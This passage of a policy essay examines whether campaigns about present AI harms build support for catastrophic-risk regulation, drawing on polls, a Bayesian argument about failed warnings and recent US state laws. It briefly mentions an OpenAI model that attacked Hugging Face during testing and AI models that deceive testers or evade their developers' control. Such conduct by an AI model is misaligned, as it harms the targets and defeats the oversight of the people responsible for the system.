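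A related worry is that a campaign can lose control of the support it gathers. People who join over concerns about jobs or data centers may follow a more skilful politician to a policy the founders never wanted. Companies might set up a body to regulate themselves, get it an official role, and use it to stop everyone's research but their own. Proponents of this argument cite the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to protect the public from the railroads. On some accounts, the railroads later used it to suppress competition. The coalition could also break up. If halting AI development caused a recession, people who joined to protect their jobs might want development to resume.

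People who seem to agree with a warning about AI may understand it differently from the person giving it. One canvasser reported that voters respond surprisingly well to the warning that "we could lose control" of AI. A sceptic answered that most of them probably mean losing control to companies, employers and governments, not to machines.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* replies that the case should still include extinction but open with harms that move people to act, because without an organised public the industry's lobbyists will defeat any safeguard. Describing how this works in practice, an Australian volunteer who campaigns to pause AI development estimated that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other grievances. The volunteer said that when politicians raise data centers, the group sticks to the facts and brings the conversation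 back to extinction.

The charge of concealment seems answerable, since a speaker can mention the larger fear in the same conversation, before asking for a signature or a donation. The charge about policy is harder to answer, because even a completely candid campaigner may attract supporters who want different laws.

### Trust in the people who warn

The best direct evidence on whether people see the warnings as advertising comes from a September 2026 poll that Public First ran for Politico. About half of respondents said AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, The Express Tribune reports. Another 26% said such statements are marketing to make the products seem more powerful or important. Because people can exaggerate in good faith, this question about sincerity doesn't show how many respondents think the leaders exaggerate.

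Trust in the same leaders is low. In the Quinnipiac University poll that found 73% of Americans concerned about a threat to human survival, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. At least 47% therefore both distrusted the leaders and worried about the threat, so many people don't need to trust executives to fear what they are building. Distrust may even be a reason for the fear, since a dangerous technology is more alarming when you don't trust the people who control it.

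Most people in a Blue Rose survey did not trust reassurances about AI from leaders in government and the technology industry. Of the 2,716 people surveyed on 10 March, only 26% trusted these leaders' statement that AI will not cause widespread job losses, and 67% distrusted it. The claim that AI's economic gains will benefit everyone did somewhat better, with 36% trusting it and 56% not. Together with the Public First result, this suggests that people may believe an executive more readily when the statement seems to go against the company's interest. But nobody has tested both kinds of statement on the same people, and Public First asked whether people believed the speaker was sincere, while Blue Rose asked whether they trusted the claim.

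The tobacco comparison overstates public hostility, at least in Britain. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* reports that most Britons have a negative opinion of AI firms but dislike tobacco and gambling firms far more.

These polls cover company leaders, so they offer little evidence about how people would view a resigning employee, a bereaved parent or a campaigner. No published experiment appears to have measured whether people see a message that makes this link as hype. Hoes and Gilardi, Trippenbach and colleagues, and Social Change Lab don't report this even for messages about a single harm, and Engagious doesn't say how many participants suspected fearmongering. Campaign firms may have tested this privately.

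### When a warning turns out to be wrong

Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, has said that AI safety advocates have a "crying wolf" problem, because people start to discount their predictions as companies keep releasing systems that don't end the world. Others doubt this because the public has heard warnings about thinking machines since the science fiction of the 1950s and hasn't stopped listening. Polls show no general fatigue, and YouGov found no less concern about AI ending humanity in 2026 than in 2023. Concern might have been higher without the earlier warnings, though, and no published AI experiment appears to have shown people a failed warning and then measured their response to a new one.

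Bayes' rule shows how much a failed warning should matter. Suppose a campaigner puts the chance of an AI disaster in the next ten years at 10%. Daniel gives a 50% chance to this estimate being right and a 50% chance to there being no danger at all. A disaster-free decade has a 90% chance of happening if the campaigner is right, and a 100% chance if there is no danger. After such a decade, Daniel's belief in the estimate should fall from 50% to 0.9 ÷ 1.9, or about 47%. If the campaigner had said 90%, it should fall to 0.1 ÷ 1.1, or about 9%.

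People may react quite differently, and many who hear "10%" remember only "disaster". The calculation still gives a reason to avoid confident claims with near dates, particularly about the present harm that opens the message. A decade without disaster would be only weak evidence against Hubinger's 10% estimate, but anyone can check in 2031 whether 75% of jobs have ended, as the advertisement promises.

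## Whether concern about present harms becomes support for catastrophic-risk policy

A listener who trusts the speaker and worries about both present harms and catastrophic risk may still want the government to act only on chatbot safety. Trippenbach and colleagues make the fullest case that concern about present harms can lead to rules on catastrophic risk, and American polls and laws from 2025 and 2026 allow a rough check of that claim.

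### The argument and its steps

Their argument runs as follows:

1. Stories about present harms, such as a teenager's suicide, make AI more salient.
2. Salience creates what they call "policy demand". When the public ignores an issue, officials and lobbyists largely settle it among themselves. When several groups of voters press politicians about it, politicians have a reason to act against the industry's wishes.
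3. The resulting rules can be broader than the grievance that prompted them. Anger over chatbot suicides could bring in safety testing before release, independent audits, liability for harm, and transparency rules with protection for whistleblowers.
4. Such rules give regulators skills and powers that they can later use against catastrophic risk.

Their model is environmental policy, in which separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy merged into one lasting cause. They offer the comparison as a heuristic, not a prediction. The comparison is limited because Congress still wrote separate laws for clean air and endangered species, and different agencies enforce them.

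Trippenbach and colleagues warn that reform could stop at age restrictions on chatbots or symbolic bans. Parental controls and content warnings might calm the public without giving any regulator new powers, and companies could dismiss the campaign as a moral panic. To avoid this, they want campaigners to present each harm as evidence that AI needs general rules. So they don't expect concern about present harms to become support for catastrophic-risk policy unless someone connects the two.

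The evidence on whether present harms make AI a priority is mixed. Searches for "AI regulation" jumped after the news of Adam Raine's death, but nine months later few voters named AI as a top issue. Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026, while the share who were more concerned than excited about AI barely changed. More people can expect a particular harm without the public becoming more worried about AI in general.

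Jain reports one sign that harms affecting people directly create demand for policy. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. That demand is narrow, though, because banning automation in factories does nothing about a model escaping its developers' control.

*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), which modelled how people's attitudes depend on one another, found that awareness of AI did not lead directly to support for legal rules either. One of the strongest predictors of support was whether people thought existing regulation was adequate. People who feared that AI might become uncontrollable also tended to worry more about misinformation and weak regulation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, found more support for regulation among people who saw AI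 as a high risk, and no clear effect of ideology or trust in government. These findings are correlations, but they suggest that explaining how little the law currently requires may build support as effectively as making an audience more afraid.

### Which policies serve which risk

Carry-over also depends on which policies people end up supporting, because many of them help with only one kind of risk.

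| Policy | Present harms | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests before release | Yes, if testers check for harm to users | Yes, if testers check for deception and help with weapons |
| Independent audits | Yes | Yes, if auditors can examine the most powerful models |
| Incident reports | Yes | Yes, if companies must report escapes and deception |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |
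| Liability for harm | Yes | Partly |
| Age checks for companion chatbots | Yes | No |
| Penalties for sexual deepfakes | Yes | No |
| Retraining for displaced workers | Yes | No |
| Limits on training the most powerful systems | Slightly, by slowing data center construction | Yes |
| Guaranteed off switch for those systems | Very little | Yes, if it works |

Some policies can reduce both present harms and catastrophic risks, but only if legislators write them broadly. A rule requiring tests before public release would not have covered the OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing it. Liability also becomes a weaker deterrent once the damages exceed what a company can pay. A large company can pay damages for a wrongful death, but no company could pay for a pandemic that killed millions, so the threat of a lawsuit gives companies too little reason to prevent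 one.

### What the AI Policy Institute asked

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely US voters, recruited from online panels, on 10 and 11 June 2026. The reported margin of error is 4.2 points. Support for government oversight of advanced AI ranged from 59% to 78% across the eight ways the survey asked about it. The last column of the table comes from the full question wording in the institute's *AI Toplines* (2026).

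| Question | For oversight | Against | Dangers named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | Bioweapons, AI evading human control |
| Support or oppose required safety tests before release | 71% | 13% | Large-scale harm, use as a weapon |
| Focus on safety review or on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% | Cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks, threats to critical infrastructure |
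| Formal review, as for new drugs, or light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% | None |
| Required or voluntary review | 65% | 22% | None |
| Support or oppose a formal review before release | 65% | 19% | "Serious risks" to public safety |
| Standards led by government or by companies | 62% | 24% | Unspecified risks to the public and national security |
| Support or oppose national-security testing | 59% | 23% | Cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks |

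None of the eight questions mentioned chatbots, deepfakes, biased decisions or lost jobs, so the survey cannot be used to compare people who had just heard about a present harm with people who had not. Only one question mentioned AI evading human control, and most of the dangers the questions described concerned national security.

Naming frightening dangers didn't reliably raise support. The question about national-security testing listed three kinds of attack and got the least support, while the choice between required and voluntary review named no danger and got 65%. The alternative offered seems to have mattered more, since oversight got the most support when the alternative was "no regulation". But the questions differ in several ways. The institute says it used split samples for some topics, yet the published results show no reduced sample for any of the eight questions. If everyone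 answered all of them, voters who had read about bioweapons in one question may still have had them in mind when answering later ones.

The survey's questions on local data centers came closest to joining the two kinds of risk. One option allowed data centers if the AI systems in them were subject to "guardrails", which could include protection against extreme risks and retraining for workers. Respondents preferred this option to unregulated data centers by 73% to 6%, and to a local ban by 47% to 38%. The institute did not offer either measure alone, so the results don't show which one attracted people.

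The survey's highest figure, 86% for a guaranteed off switch, came from a different kind of question, in which voters agreed or disagreed with a statement that the most powerful AI systems should have such a switch. People tend to agree with statements in surveys, and this one included no drawbacks or opposing arguments. Voters also weren't told how the switch would work. The institute notes that it could mean controlling access to specialised chips, withdrawing a model from service or cutting the power to a data center. Voters who support an off switch in general might disagree about each of these.

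### Agreement and priority

Support for the off switch, like support for disclosing safety-test results, is already so high that a message linking present harms to catastrophic risk could raise it only a little. Even if every undecided voter came to agree, support would reach only 95%. Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026), an April survey of 2,840 voters, found that 57% wanted significant government regulation of AI and another 34% wanted some. Engagious's groups backed specific safety measures whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so campaigners may not need to raise fear to win support for those measures.

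Support has more room to grow for policies that would sharply restrict AI development. The AI Policy Institute asked voters about a temporary ban on building systems more powerful than today's, to last until research proved them safe. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. A campaigner for the ban would therefore have to persuade many voters who prefer standards, and present harms are an awkward starting point because most of them seem to call for standards.

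Support for regulation can also be shallow. When Verasight asked who should be primarily responsible for AI safety, 43% said the companies, 28% the government and 26% an independent body. Voters polled by the AI Policy Institute preferred government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. These answers don't strictly conflict, since a person can hold companies responsible for safety and want the government to set the standards, but legislators could cite the two polls in support of different policies.

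Far more voters agree with policies to control AI than treat AI as a priority. In a poll taken a week before the AI Policy Institute's, 6% of voters named AI among their top two issues, while 86% in the Institute's poll wanted an off switch. Politicians have little to fear from voters who agree with a policy but vote on other issues. Their most engaged constituents may be an exception, because Verasight found that 71% of people who vote in primaries wanted significant regulation.

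In Utah, broad public support was not enough to bring an AI safety bill to a vote on the House floor. According to Deseret News (2026), a January poll found that more than 90% of the state's voters supported every component of the bill, about 80% of them strongly. In a separate survey, 80% of Utah voters said that monitoring a child's use of AI was mainly the parents' job, and only 3% named the state government.

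If campaigners need the public to give AI a higher priority, present harms look useful, since the American ranking of messages found that those about jobs and children appealed most. But making people care more about chatbots and children may increase pressure only for chatbot laws. Recent legislation gives some idea of whether it also increases pressure for catastrophic-risk policy.

### Chatbot laws and frontier-model laws

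American states have passed two kinds of AI safety law since 2025. Chatbot laws protect users, especially children. Frontier-model laws cover the developers of the most powerful systems and are meant to prevent catastrophes.

| Law | Signed | Aim | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | Prevent catastrophes | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection |
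| California SB 243 | 13 October 2025 | Protect chatbot users | Disclosure that the user is talking to AI, procedures for self-harm |
| Illinois SB 315 | 6 July 2026 | Make AI laboratories safer | Independent audits |
| California SB 1119 ("Adam's Law") | 10 September 2026 | Protect children | Risk assessments before release, audits, incident reports, age checks, liability |
| New York's companion chatbot law | 28 October 2026 | Protect children | A ban on a dozen "unsafe" features |

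Supporters of the two California laws of 2025 made different arguments. Those who backed SB 53 focused on "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as "serious injury to more than 50 people" or damages of $1 billion, according to The New Republic. That threshold is much lower than mass death, but the definition also covers a model that evades its developer's control. SB 243's supporters focused on the safety of young users. Senator Steve Padilla introduced the bill in January 2025, and it drew more attention after the reports on Raine and on Meta's chatbots (Rowe, 2025, *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots*).

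There is little sign that the chatbot cases produced SB 53. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the bill's transparency and whistleblower provisions in July 2025, a month before the Raine story broke. New York's legislature had already passed a frontier-model bill, the RAISE Act, in June. Trippenbach and colleagues call mobilising the public around everyday harms "necessary", but both bills advanced far without it. The publicity could still have helped SB 53 in its final stage, since Governor Gavin Newsom signed it about a month after the story broke.

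In October, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, his office listed it beside SB 243 in an announcement of child-safety measures (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025). The announcement came too late to help SB 53 pass, and it also listed laws on data breaches and police use of AI. Concern for children also didn't guarantee Newsom's signature. EPIC, a privacy group, notes that he vetoed AB 1064, which would have limited chatbots more strictly than SB 243.

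Frontier-model laws seem to have spread mainly by imitation. Dunne's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the third part of what looks like a coordinated set with California's and New York's. Only these three states had such laws by October 2026, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). By contrast, legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills that year, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026).

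### Adam's Law

Adam's Law is the best test of the claim that present harms lead to general rules, because a boy's suicide inspired it and his parents campaigned for it. It passed the California Senate by 39 to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4. *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, lists its provisions as risk assessments before release, independent audits, incident reports and liability. Trippenbach and colleagues had predicted almost exactly these measures ten months earlier. They had feared that reform would stop at age limits, but it went well beyond them.

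However, all of these measures apply to companion chatbots. The law requires a company to assess whether a new chatbot could harm a child, but not whether the underlying model deceives its testers. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic negotiated an exemption because it doesn't allow users under 18. That exemption makes sense in a child-safety law but wouldn't in a law on catastrophic risk, because Anthropic is one of the leading developers of powerful AI.

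Forlini also reports that OpenAI helped shape this law and then supported it, a year after arguing against state AI laws. A company may find it cheaper to accept strict rules on one product than general rules on its models. If so, narrow laws will be easier to pass.

The two kinds of law are administered largely separately. Under Adam's Law, the state's attorney general oversees incident reports. Under SB 53, companies report critical incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom. The attorney general enforces penalties under both, so that office may gain experience from one kind of case that it can use in the other.

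Ideas may have travelled in the opposite direction to the one Trippenbach and colleagues expected. SB 243 had no audits or incident reporting comparable to those in Adam's Law. By the time Adam's Law passed, SB 53 already required frontier developers to report incidents, and Illinois had passed its audit law. The drafters of Adam's Law could have borrowed both ideas, though regulators of aircraft and medicines used similar tools long before AI.

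SB 813, the broadest of California's recent AI laws, came from a warning about catastrophe. Newsom signed it in September 2026, and it sets up a voluntary system in which independent organisations assess AI models. Its author, Jerry McNerney, said that the most powerful systems "pose real threats to humanity" (Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). Newsom signed it together with AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors (Ramos, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote AB 1405 and co-wrote Adam's Law with two others. Auditors who gain experience on chatbots could later examine frontier models, and the carry-over argument depends on this kind of shared capacity.

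### A bill that joined the two

Utah's legislature considered a bill that explicitly linked present-day AI harms to catastrophic risk. HB 286, by the Republican Doug Fiefia, would have required developers of frontier models to publish "public safety and child protection plans" and risk assessments, and to report safety incidents (Utah Legislature, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments*, 2026).

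Nine parents whose children had died or been harmed after heavy use of AI-driven platforms wrote to Utah's leaders in support of a state bill on frontier models. One of them, Jennie DeSerio, blames TikTok's recommendations for her son's suicide. Route Fifty's *As White House blocks Utah AI bill* (2026) quotes their letter as saying that AI's risks "are not hypothetical" and that a powerful industry was again dismissing concern. They were making the shared-cause argument, and their own losses had led them to support the bill. But they were a very small group with exceptional reasons to distrust the companies, and they could support the bill without fearing a catastrophe.

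HB 286 failed anyway. President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws made an exception for child safety (KUER, 2026), but the White House called the bill "unfixable" in a memo of 12 February. Deseret News reports that the House speaker, Mike Schultz, said it "went well beyond protecting kids". Meanwhile, Fiefia's separate chatbot bill, HB 438, passed the House. The White House would probably also have opposed a bill on frontier models alone, so linking child safety to catastrophic risk may not have hurt HB 286's chances.

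*AI Policy Contagion*, from R Street, a think tank that opposes most of these laws, accuses states of pairing child safety with frontier rules to get around the president's order. Supporters might call the pairing a coalition, but an exception for child safety gives legislators a reason to put the two in separate bills.

Politicians can also trade one kind of protection for the other. Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, reports that in June the administration offered to back federal laws on children's online safety, deepfakes and age verification if Congress blocked state AI laws. Under such a deal, public concern about children and deepfakes would help remove the states' rules on frontier models. Voters might not welcome that, since only 16% in the AI Policy Institute's survey wanted to bar states from regulating AI.

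A Senate draft from September comes closer to what Trippenbach and colleagues hope for. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Unless the final text exempted chatbot laws, a bill meant to prevent a catastrophe could override Adam's Law, which parents had fought for.
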